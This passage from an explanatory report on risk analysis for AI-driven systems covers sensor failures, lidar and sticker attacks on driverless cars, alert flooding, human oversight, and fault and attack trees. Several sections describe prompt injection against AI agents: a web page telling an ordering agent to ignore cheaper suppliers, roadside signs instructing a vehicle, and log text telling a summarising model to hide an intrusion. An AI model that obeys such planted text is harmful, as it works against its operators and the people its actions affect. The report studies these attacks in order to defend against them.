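Each cause needs a different remedy. Retraining may help against a misleading object, but it cannot restore data that a jammer has destroyed. A car that slows down when its lidar data disappear is better protected against both jamming and dirt, and the company does not first have to work out which of the two caused the loss.

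### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous it can be to rely on a single sensor, even without AI or an attacker. Its flight software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that data from only one sensor could activate MCAS. This sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

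In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, which killed 346 people in total, faulty data from one angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS to force the aircraft into repeated dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings, so the second sensor could not prevent the dives.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later required new software and an alert for pilots when the sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. If the two readings do not match, the aircraft now switches MCAS off. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. This is enough for MCAS because pilots can fly without it. A driverless car at 60 km/h cannot switch off its perception, so it needs either another source of information or a safe way to stop.

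The sensor was only part of the problem. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* puts most of the blame on a software mistake that allowed MCAS to start again each time the pilots corrected it, which happened 24 times on the Lion Air flight. In this account, a small change would have made MCAS harmless even when a bad reading triggered it. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* quotes congressional investigators' finding that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure". Among other things, engineers had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react.

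An analyst should therefore examine both how often a sensor fails and what the software does with its readings. The angle-of-attack sensor was a critical element because one wrong reading could produce repeated commands. Boeing's changes addressed both the wrong readings and the repeated commands.

### How much does redundancy help?

The obvious remedy is to add sensors and let them vote. Suppose three sensors each answer the question "Is there an obstacle ahead?" and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. The car goes with the majority, so it makes a mistake only when at least two are wrong. If p is the error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

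3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.01, this is 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent. Voting has made the error rate more than thirty times lower.

But sensors can fail together. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once for one shared reason, such as fog, a power cut or an error in the software that all of them use. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures are of this kind. All three sensors then fail together 0.1 percent of the time, and each also fails by itself 0.9 percent of the time. The total is

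0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124

or about 0.12 percent, four times the earlier figure. The common cause accounts for most of it, so extra sensors achieve little:

| Sensors | Wrong majority, independent failures | Wrong majority, one tenth common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

The tenth is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the sensors. Three cameras behind the same dirty windscreen have much more in common than a camera, a radar and a lidar, but even these different sensors may share a cable, a clock or a power supply.

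The calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can choose when the sensors fail. An attacker who controls a channel that all three sensors share can make them all wrong at once, and voting then offers no protection, however many sensors there are.

Several sensors of the same type may also provide less redundancy than they appear to. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that lidars on the same car interfere with each other if they scan the same area, so only one is likely to cover each area. An attacker may need to deceive only that unit. Where lidars overlap, an attacker could use several lasers.

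The company also has to decide how many of the three sensors must detect an obstacle before the car brakes. Suppose their errors are independent. If one detection is enough, the car misses an obstacle only one time in a million, when all three sensors miss it. But when the road is clear, at least one sensor reports an obstacle 2.97 percent of the time, and an attacker can stop the car by fooling any one of them. If all three must agree, the rates of missed obstacles and false alarms are swapped, and an attacker can cause a collision by hiding an obstacle from any one sensor. Requiring two of the three to agree is a compromise between these rules.

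An attacker can use a mirror to make a car's lidar detect an obstacle that its camera does not. This disagreement could mean an attack, but it could also mean that the camera has missed something. Braking is usually the safer response, but not if another car is close behind.

Combining data from different kinds of sensors, known as fusion, makes most attacks harder, because an object that an attacker has erased from the lidar data may be clearly visible to a camera. But some attacks have overcome fusion, for example by using an object shaped to fool both camera and lidar, or by changing the lidar data that the fusion program weights most heavily. Researchers have tested far too few attacks against fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only four had been evaluated on systems that fuse several sensors.

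### Lasers against a moving car

Earlier laser attacks had targeted lidars moving at no more than 5 km/h. In February 2025, Sato and colleagues presented a device that follows a car's lidar from the roadside and aims lasers at it. They tested it on a private road against a human-driven car, at speeds of up to 60 km/h and distances of up to 110 metres. With a pedestrian standing beside the lane, they made four runs at each speed and checked whether a detection program could still find the person in the lidar data.

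The table compares two commercial lidars at 60 km/h. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, which lets a lidar recognise its own pulses. The Horizon lacks this feature, so the researchers used a simpler attack on it.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detection without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
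| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The Horizon results are alarming because the attack hid the pedestrian until it was almost too late to stop. But the 96 percent success rate does not apply to all lidars. On the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres, where the program would otherwise have found the pedestrian every time. At 20 to 30 metres, the program missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50 percent success rate is no evidence that the laser had any effect.

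To find out whether an attack could cause a crash, the researchers tested a small automated vehicle with an older lidar and Autoware, a free driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car without an attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in its lidar data. The researchers did not test an automated vehicle at 60 km/h, and the companies that run commercial robotaxis may have defences that Autoware lacks.

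Lidar makers introduced fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and its security benefit is a side effect. Stronger fingerprints can require more laser power, which may endanger people's eyes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* proposes a chip that chooses random parameters for every pulse, so that even an attacker who knows how the defence works cannot predict the next ones.

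Developers can also test their detection programs without a laser. *ATLAS* (2026) adds emulated attacks to recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, basing them on the share of lidar points that real attacks have removed. This lets developers compare many programs in realistic traffic, but it does not show whether an attacker could keep a laser on target in a real street.

### Stickers against commercial cars

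Attacks on traffic-sign recognition are cheaper, since they need only a printed pattern. Researchers had mostly tested them on their own models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the same 2025 conference, tests them on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States.

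Researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and tested them on four cars. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers using two publicly available models and hoped the stickers would also fool the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, although only one of the four cars recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

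Two of the 30 combinations, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time, and the other 28 always failed. The average success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for attacks transferred between models in the original papers. As with blind spots, the average is misleading, because an attacker who knew which car and sticker to choose would have succeeded in all three runs.

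The researchers suggest that the cars' memory may explain much of the gap. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared and removed it only after driving past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers have an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, the chance that they work at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one detection is enough. Even with only a 10 percent chance of success at each moment, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

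Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The car that missed the stop signs had this kind of memory for them, while the only car without it resisted every attack. The results also provide little evidence about false signs, since the tests on the cars used only stickers that hide real ones.

### Are the laboratory attacks realistic?

Critics of this research object that its attackers have powers they would not have on a real road. The tests on commercial cars and much of the survey by Zhang and colleagues support this objection. Many studies assume that the attacker knows the victim's model in detail. One attack, for example, uses false satellite signals to distort lidar data, but the attacker needs the victim's own lidar image to design it. Attacks often have to work over many camera frames or lidar scans in a row, which is much harder than fooling a system once. Real driving programs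 also contain simple safeguards that research versions leave out. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of moving objects and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving, in which case an attack that depends on a false prediction for a parked car would fail.

But attackers' abilities improve, so an objection to these attacks that was correct in 2019 may no longer hold. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying false laser signals to Apollo created no obstacles, partly because a real car produces many more points than the attack could add. Early attacks could add only a few hundred points, but according to *SLAMSpoof*, the strongest can now control about 7,000.

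The commercial tests also limited the attacker, because Wang and colleagues designed their stickers without access to the cars' software and had to use them without changes. A determined attacker could buy the same car and revise the design until it worked. Software updates in the meantime might remove the weakness or introduce another.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat laboratory success rates as the probability that an attack on a commercial car will succeed. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the vulnerabilities, since two of the sticker attacks worked every time on a car that people can buy. It also does not apply to dirt, fog and broken sensors, which can cause problems without an attacker.

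The rental company should test its own cars, with the sensors and software that its customers will use. On a closed track, it can cover a lidar, delay a camera's data or put stickers on a road sign, then check whether the car slows down in time. It should repeat these tests after every software update. A car that passes may still fail against a new attack. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) recommends combining several kinds of protection because an attacker who adapts may get past any one of them. The company could use different types of sensors, separate power supplies and a low speed limit that applies whenever the sensors disagree.

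## The decision cycle around the model

Even when the sensors work and the model's output is correct, a person or another system has to act on it. Suppose a security model at the rental company flags an intruder on the update server at night. The alert waits in a queue until morning, and by then the server has sent a corrupted perception model to every car. Testing the security model's accuracy would not have revealed this weakness.

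The decision cycle is a repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and a model is one step in it. The best-known description comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who called the steps observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). For example, a fighter pilot sees an aircraft, works out whose it is and what it will probably do, chooses a manoeuvre and turns. The turn changes what both pilots see, so the cycle starts again.

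In his 1995 briefing *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Boyd stressed that orientation shapes the other three steps and that feedback from them shapes orientation. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes a path in Boyd's sketch that runs straight from orientation to action. A trained pilot can act this way, without a separate decision step, and so can an automatic brake.

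Speed matters in war, but it is little help if the adversary controls what the faster side observes. *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021) describes the military race to develop AI as an attempt to decide and act faster than the adversary. The operations research society INFORMS (2010) calls it an over-simplification to summarise Boyd's work as "the shorter OODA loop always wins", as people often do.

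### Where the model sits

In the rental company's cars, the sensors observe, the perception and location blocks orient, and the control block decides and acts. The control room has its own slower cycle, in which staff watch the screens, work out what is happening, decide whether to stop a car, and send the command.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) represents such arrangements as two linked OODA loops, one for the person and one for the machine, which may run at very different speeds. The analyst asks what could go wrong with the information at every point where it passes between the loops. The machine's output may be inaccurate, change too often or take too long to understand.

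An attacker can use these links without touching the model or its training data:

| Method | Example at the rental company | The model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what the model observes | Park a van between the depot's camera and the gate | Reports correctly that nobody is in view |
| Overload the people who check | Cause hundreds of harmless alerts | Flags each suspicious event as designed |
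| Shift the threshold for action | Cause false alarms until staff respond only to the highest scores | Gives a real intrusion the same score as before |
| Delay the response | Block the link that carries the stop command | Detects the fault at once |
| Corrupt the monitoring data | Feed the security model yesterday's activity log | Finds nothing unusual in the log |

An analyst who tests only the model will therefore underestimate V, the probability of serious harm given an attack. The test has to cover every step from the event to the action, including the people and communication links.

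### Two hundred false alerts

The rental company's security team can check 50 alerts a day. On an ordinary day it receives 41, one of them real, and checks them all. An attacker then adds 200 false alerts by doing harmless things that look like an intrusion. The team now has 241 alerts, and if it picks 50 at random, the chance that it checks the real one is

50/241 ≈ 0.21

The chance has fallen from 100 percent to about 21 percent only because the mix of events has changed. The model is as accurate as before on each kind of event.

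If an intruder adds f false alerts, the team's chance of checking the real one is 50/(41 + f) once f exceeds nine, the team's spare capacity. The chance falls to 50 percent with 59 false alerts and to 10 percent with 459. An attack in several steps is harder to hide. If the intruder triggers one real alert on each of three days and adds 200 false alerts each day, the team has about a 50 percent chance of checking at least one of the real alerts.

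If the team worked through the queue in order instead of picking alerts at random, it would eventually reach every one. But one day's flood leaves 191 alerts unchecked, and with room for only nine extra a day, the team would need about three weeks to catch up. An attacker who struck the day after the flood could have almost four days before anybody opened the alert about the attack.

Generating two hundred false alerts may not take much effort. Johnson mentions a car company that put a fake vehicle control unit online and recorded 25,000 break-in attempts in under three days. If one in 40 such attempts triggered an alert, ordinary background attacks would produce more than 200 alerts a day.

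Grouping similar alerts defends well against a crude flood. If the 200 false alerts are alike, the team can treat them as one item and has only 42 items to check. The attacker can respond by varying the false alerts, or by making the real intrusion resemble them so that the team dismisses it with the rest. Ranking alerts by the model's score also helps, as long as the attacker cannot produce false ones with higher scores.

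Raising the threshold is more dangerous. Suppose the team keeps only the 50 highest-scoring alerts and automatically discards the rest. The queue looks manageable again, but if the real alert scored 60th, nobody will see it.

Alerts can overwhelm people even without an attacker. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, recount a 2009 crash on the Washington metro, where a train hit a stopped train. Nine people died and more than 80 were injured. An alarm had warned dispatchers that a faulty track circuit at that location would not detect a stopped train. But the dispatchers received about 8,000 such alarms a week, or one every 75 seconds, and did not treat this one as unusual. Kroll and Berzins call this alarm fatigue.

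### The false tweet of 2013

Automated decisions avoid the queue but leave less time to discover that an observation is false. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Phishing attempts on AP's corporate network preceded the attack, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

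The tweet appeared at 1:08 p.m. in New York. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that the Dow Jones index fell 143 points, or 1 percent, in two minutes. The agency quickly said the report was false, and the index had recovered by 1:18. The S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data quoted by the Daily Maverick. A US grand jury later indicted two alleged members of a group called the Syrian Electronic Army. Both were still at large, according to KSL's *2 Syrian nationals indicted in pro-Assad hacking scheme*.

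Experts disagreed about what the trading programs had reacted to. Some thought the programs had read the tweet. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on such programs, told Dawn that many of them simply counted positive and negative words. Others thought that human traders had read the tweet and briefly stopped buying, and that the programs had reacted to the pause. In either case, the programs could have worked as their owners intended, and the false observation came from an account that none of those owners controlled.

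*Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) shows why a single firm might not have waited before reacting to the tweet. The paper uses the tweet as a natural experiment to compare firms that post standing offers to buy and sell on the Toronto Stock Exchange. When prices moved, the faster firms cancelled their outdated offers before anybody could take them, and slower firms bore more of the losses. The faster firms were then first in the queue with offers at the new prices. The paper estimates a faster firm's advantage at $0.79 per second in the moments after the tweet. A firm that paused to check the news would have given up this advantage, even though the news was false. A pause that an exchange imposes on every firm would not have this drawback.

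Checking a second source is the obvious protection. Adam Sussman, a market researcher, told Dawn that professional investors would have looked for confirmation from Bloomberg or Thomson Reuters. Investors who did so in 2013 would have found no confirmation there.

That rule would have worked less well on 7 April 2025, when a false report said that President Trump might pause most of his tariffs for 90 days. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8 percent swing in share prices within about 30 minutes, apparently because one person had misinterpreted an official's comment. According to PolitiFact, the television channel CNBC showed the claim on screen, and Reuters then published a story that relied on CNBC. An investor could therefore have found the claim in two reputable sources that were not independent. This is another common-cause failure, with news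 organisations in place of sensors. To confirm a report, a trading program needs a source that obtained the information separately.

### Instructions hidden in data

The trading programs accepted a false statement as fact, and an AI agent that reads the same kind of text can also accept it as an order. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that this weakness is built into today's agents.

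Suppose the water utility's ordering agent compares chlorine prices online. Its language model receives a single sequence of tokens that contains the utility's instructions, an employee's request and the text of a supplier's web page. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which tokens are instructions the model should follow. If the page contains an instruction for AI agents to ignore cheaper suppliers, the model may follow it. This kind of prompt injection happens at the observing step, before the agent has made any decision.

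Raghavan and Schneier consider three fixes and reject them all. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can include the same markers. They can train the model to give some instructions priority, but an attacker can claim that priority. They can add a separate model to check the text, but that model can be attacked too. Cutting an agent off from untrusted sources would not work either, because it has to read them to be useful.

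They conclude that an agent can have only two of three properties: fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure one is slow because it has to verify everything, and a fast and secure one must have limited abilities. The problem can also outlast a single task, because poisoned text may remain in the agent's memory.

The argument about language models is strong, and Raghavan and Schneier are careful to say only that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's models. Their objection to a second model is weaker. A second model does give attackers another target, but if it has to approve the text before the agent acts, an attacker has to fool both models. Two similar language models probably share many weaknesses, so, as with similar sensors, the second adds less protection than it seems to. It is still useful against casual attackers,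 though a persistent one can keep trying.

The choice between fast, smart and secure is also less strict for a whole system than for a model. The utility's agent might read 1,000 web pages in an hour and propose three payments. The utility can let it read quickly and have an employee verify only the payments. Engineers can enforce this check outside the language model by giving the agent no access to the bank account, so that text on a web page cannot grant it access. The agent may still recommend the wrong supplier, so the employee needs to check the price and account number against a source other than the agent's summary.

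Raghavan and Schneier contrast written text, which can contain any claim, with the radar signals that Boyd's pilots relied on, which had to obey physics. The contrast is partly right, though attackers can fool physical sensors too, as the laser attacks on lidar showed. Attacking sensors requires equipment and a position near the target, whereas a sentence takes almost no effort to write and can reach thousands of agents at once.

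### Text that a vehicle can read

Some robots and experimental vehicles use models that process images and language together. For such a model, a roadside sign is both an object and text. An attacker could put up a sign with instructions to turn into a closed street. The camera would record it accurately, and the model might read every word correctly.

The company cannot solve this by having its cars ignore all text in the scene, because a car has to follow some instructions from strangers, such as a road worker's "Stop" board. A human driver considers who could have put a sign there and whether it makes sense, for instance whether there are roadworks behind it. A car could compare the sign with a map or a notice from the city, but a genuine emergency sign may appear in neither.

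The company can instead limit how text on signs affects the car's driving. Its control block could let a sign slow or stop the car but never make it drive faster, leave the road or disregard a detected pedestrian. An attacker with a painted board could still stop cars and perhaps block a street, but stopping usually does less harm than a wrong turn into a crowd. The rule has to be in ordinary software outside the model, because a rule in the model's instructions would be more text, which an attacker's sign could contradict.

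### Attacks on the monitoring

A company usually learns about a fault from logs, alarms and performance reports. If an attacker corrupts these, the fault can continue while monitoring shows nothing unusual. Kroll and Berzins note that such tampering is hard to detect. Altered data often leave no obvious evidence, whereas a theft becomes visible when somebody publishes the stolen data. In 2022 they considered it largely unknown how often break-ins at AI systems led to altered data.

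The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how misleading a faulty indicator can be, though no attacker was involved. According to Kroll and Berzins, the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic at night when an airspeed sensor failed. The crew could have survived this, but the pilot pulled the nose too high and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning turned off when the nose was exceptionally high and the danger was greatest, because the system processed extreme values incorrectly. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it would have restarted the warning and so discouraged the pilot from continuing.

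Security tools that use AI have the same weakness as other agents. Suppose the rental company has a language model summarise its activity logs each morning. The logs contain text that outsiders chose, such as the subject lines of emails or the names they typed at failed logins. An intruder could use this text to tell the model that the night's activity was routine maintenance, so that the summary hides the intrusion. If the tool can also block accounts or restart servers, an intruder might be able to use those powers against the company.

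The company can keep a second copy of the logs on a computer that the monitored systems cannot alter, and compare it with the original. It can also create harmless test events at random times and check that each produces an alert and that somebody responds. During the flood described earlier, only about one test in five would have received a response, so the team would have noticed the overload within days. A test event that produces no alert suggests the monitoring has failed or someone has tampered with it.

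### Why people accept a machine's advice

Many companies present a human reviewer as the final protection. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to doubt it, weakens this protection. Kroll and Berzins reviewed research on the subject and concluded that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective.

One cause is monotony. A guard who watches camera feeds for months without an incident comes to expect that nothing will happen. Another is loss of practice. When a machine takes over ordinary driving, the driver practises less but still has to take control in the situations the machine cannot handle. Automation also tends to leave fewer people responsible for more of the system, with each of them knowing less about its current state.

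A reviewer's habit of agreeing with the model can be reasonable. If 990 of a model's 1,000 recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without reading any will be right 99 percent of the time, and a careful reviewer may not do much better. But an attacker concentrates on the model's blind spots, where most of its recommendations may be wrong, and a reviewer who learned to trust the model on common cases has little reason to become suspicious.

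Approval rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are checking the model's recommendations, because a careful reviewer would also approve most of a good model's output. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which might identify someone who approves everything in two seconds. A better test is to mix some recommendations that are known to be wrong into the reviewer's work. If the reviewer rejects 14 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is about 70 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The company has to withdraw any planted errors that the reviewer approves before they take effect.

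Specialists disagree about how far better design can help. Some argue that clear and timely feedback keeps operators attentive, while others think dividing tasks between people and machines will fail however carefully designers do it. Kroll and Berzins take a middle position. They recommend designing the division of tasks and the interface together. They also note that training reduces confusion about what a machine is doing but does not have the same effect on complacency.

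### When human oversight works

Whether a human reviewer can stop a harmful decision depends on time, information and authority. The chance of stopping it is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the reviewer examines the decision in time, that they recognise the error once they examine it, and that they can stop it once they recognise it. If each is 90 percent, the reviewer stops about 73 percent of errors. If too many alerts reduce the first probability to 21 percent, the reviewer stops only about 17 percent of errors, despite being as skilled as before.

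An operator can prevent harm only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. A car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres a second. If an operator in the control room needs five seconds, the car travels more than 80 metres in that time, so the operator cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The same operator may be very useful when a car has stopped and cannot find a way past a fallen tree. Johnson's comparison of different uses of AI shows a similar pattern. Somebody can audit a bad loan decision later, and doctors often have time for a second opinion, but self-driving cars and military tactics leave much less time for correction.

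Advice can also arrive on time but take too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based it on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If the assistant's recommendations are incomprehensible, a busy controller may start to ignore them all, including the good ones, or follow them without understanding them. The controller makes the final decision in both cases but exercises very little oversight.

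The reviewer also needs information that does not depend on the model. If the control room's screen shows only the car's object list, an operator cannot notice a pedestrian the perception block missed. A live camera picture would help, unless an attacker has interfered with the camera too. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute, because the same false input may have shaped both the explanation and the recommendation.

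Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to say no and a control that works. Kroll and Berzins describe the collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, in which ten sailors died. The crew had full authority over the ship, but for several critical moments they did not know how to exercise it. They meant to slow down but turned the ship by mistake, because they did not realise that the throttles for the two propellers were no longer linked. Confusion over which console was in control then hampered their attempts to recover.

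An office employee who has the authority to reject payments, but must explain every delay to an impatient manager, will probably approve most of them. The company should decide in advance how many mistaken rejections it will tolerate. Kroll and Berzins add that irreversible actions, such as lethal force, require more confidence beforehand because an override afterwards is useless.

When a decision must be made too quickly for a person to review, people can still set limits in advance, such as a maximum speed when the sensors disagree. When the decision can wait, a simple procedure may be enough. The water utility could hold every change to a supplier's bank details for a day while an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file. The employee then has time to check, a source the forged email could not alter, and the power to refuse the payment.

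## How failures and attacks spread through connected systems

Suppose the rental company has checked every part of its operation separately. The training data include snow, the perception model has passed its tests, the sensors work and the control-room staff respond quickly. The cars can still cause an accident, because each check relied on assumptions about the other parts, and nobody checked those assumptions.

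### Why separate checks do not add up

Parts from the same supplier may share a weakness. Suppose the city's traffic lights use cameras to keep a signal red until the crossing is clear. The city and the rental company each adapted their image model from the same free pre-trained model, and each model misses 1 in 100 cyclists with trailers. If the errors are independent, both models miss about 1 in 10,000 of these cyclists. If both inherited the weakness from the shared model, the figure could be close to 1 in 100. Neither owner can tell which case applies from its own test results, because they are the same in both.

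Errors also spread when one system's output becomes another's input. For example, cars may report slow traffic to a map service, which directs other drivers around it. If a car mistakes a row of parked vans for queuing traffic, the map service sends drivers into side streets even though its software is working correctly.

Owners may also change their parts without telling one another. Suppose the map service replaces the legal speed limit in its data with a recommended speed. The new figures are accurate and read correctly, but the cars now drive at the wrong speed. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, describes this as an interoperability hazard, in which the receiver interprets information differently from how the sender meant it. It is one of several emergent hazards, which come from the interaction between systems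 rather than a fault in one of them. Others arise when a shared resource runs short, such as a mobile network that can serve 100 cars but not 300, or when systems affect each other without a data link, such as when two cars' lidars interfere.

Attackers can use the same connections. Many attacks exploit a sequence of weaknesses in different systems, as El Hachem, Sedaghatbaf and colleagues point out in *Using Bayesian Networks for a Cyberattacks Propagation Analysis in Systems-of-Systems*. Each system's owner may have rated its own weakness as minor.

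Engineers have several established methods for tracing such connections:

| Method | Starting point | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A component | How could this part fail, and what would follow? |
| Fault tree | An accident | Which combinations of failures would cause it? |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | Which combinations of steps would achieve it? |
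| Bayesian network | A set of linked weaknesses | If one part fails, how much more likely are the others to fail? |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | The commands that control the system | When would this command, or its absence, be dangerous? |

### One part at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to military engineering in the 1940s. The analyst makes a table listing every component, how it can fail, the effect of each failure and the existing protections. For the rental company, one row might cover dirt on the lidar window, which hides nearby objects. The protection is a rule that slows the car when the lidar returns too few points. Another row might cover a lost mobile connection, which prevents the control room from stopping the car. As protection, the car stops by itself after ten seconds.

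This is a good way to find single points of failure. The row for the update server would show that one corrupted file can reach all the cars. But because the analyst considers one failure at a time, they can easily miss dangerous combinations of failures.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI because engineers developed them for random hardware failures, such as a motor wearing out at a rate its maker can measure. Software fails systematically, so the same circumstances can produce the same failure in every copy until somebody changes the design. A trained model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an engineer cannot work out its failure modes from the design. In the perception model's row of the table, the engineer might just write "misses an object", which covers every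 blind spot the model has.

### A fault tree for one car

An analyst draws a fault tree by starting with an accident and working backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the failures it joins must happen to cause the event above it, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

Suppose the accident is that a car drives past a stop sign. The figures below are invented and apply to one car on one evening. The accident happens in either of these cases:

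- The perception block misses the sign (2 percent), and the location block, which compares the detected signs with the map, fails to catch the error (10 percent).
- An attacker has compromised the shared update server and sent the car faulty software (0.1 percent).

If p, m and s are the three probabilities, and the failures are independent, the total is

pm + s − pms = 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.001 − 0.000002 = 0.002998

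or about 0.3 percent. The subtraction avoids counting an evening twice if both cases occur. The server has its own branch because it delivers the software for both blocks, so a compromise can disable the perception block and its cross-check together.

A component's Birnbaum importance measures how much the total responds to that component. The analyst calculates the total once assuming the component is certain to fail and once assuming it never fails, then subtracts the second result from the first. This difference equals the derivative of the total with respect to the component's failure probability.

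| Component | Chance of failure | Total if it certainly fails | Total if it never fails | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 2% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 0.100 |
| Location cross-check | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Update server | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.998 |

The server is the least likely of the three to fail, but the most critical. Raising its chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points adds about 0.1 percentage points to the total chance of the accident, compared with 0.01 for the perception block and 0.002 for the cross-check. It is also the only one that can cause the accident by itself.

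A perfect server would remove a third of the total risk, while a perfect perception block or a perfect cross-check would remove two thirds. The company may therefore choose to spend more on reducing perception errors, but it should still guard the server closely, because the server's Birnbaum importance shows that a small deterioration there would do the most damage.

The case for guarding the server is stronger when we consider the whole fleet. There is a 0.1 percent chance that all 100 cars receive the faulty software. The chance that separate perception errors cause ten or more cars to pass a stop sign on the same evening is less than one in a trillion if the errors are independent. They are not fully independent, since the cars share a model and often the same weather, but the server is still the clearest way for the whole fleet to fail.

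These totals are averages. At a junction with a stickered sign that the model always misses, the total is 10.1 percent, as in the table's first row.

### Attack trees

An attack tree has the same gates as a fault tree, but the analyst starts with an attacker's goal and works back to the actions that would achieve it. Probabilities are less useful here because the attacker chooses among the branches. Analysts often estimate each action's cost instead, add the costs at an AND gate and take the cheapest option at an OR gate.

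Suppose an attacker wants a rental car to drive through a stop sign without stopping. One route requires stickers that fool the model ($2,000) and removing the sign from the map ($5,000), for a total of $7,000. The other requires access to the update server ($20,000) and a way past the check on new software ($30,000), for a total of $50,000. An attacker who cares only about cost will choose the first route.

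If the map supplier starts verifying deletions and this raises the attacker's cost for that step to $60,000, the sticker route costs $62,000. The server route is then cheaper, so the attack as a whole costs $50,000. Further protection of the map would be wasted against this attacker. But the routes do different amounts of damage, and someone who wants to disrupt the whole city may have preferred the server from the start.

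El Hachem and colleagues list three limits of attack trees. The gates allow only simple, definite relationships, so the analyst cannot record that one successful step makes another 30 percent likely. Each step can only succeed or fail. The tree also cannot show that two steps on the same level influence each other, which matters a great deal when an attack spreads between systems.

### A Bayesian network for a quarry

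A Bayesian network removes these limits. The analyst draws a diagram in which each point is an uncertain event and each arrow runs from one event to another that depends on it. A table for each event gives its probability for every combination of the events that lead to it. Software can then calculate how a change to one event affects the others.

El Hachem and colleagues built such a network for an imagined quarry where driverless vehicles carry stone. A remote control room sends the vehicles their routes and speeds, and a human operator can take over. The network contained three weaknesses: interference with radio signals, false signals relayed to a lidar, and a weakness in the cameras. Their procedure drew an arrow wherever exploiting one weakness created the conditions for another, as radio interference did for the lidar attack.

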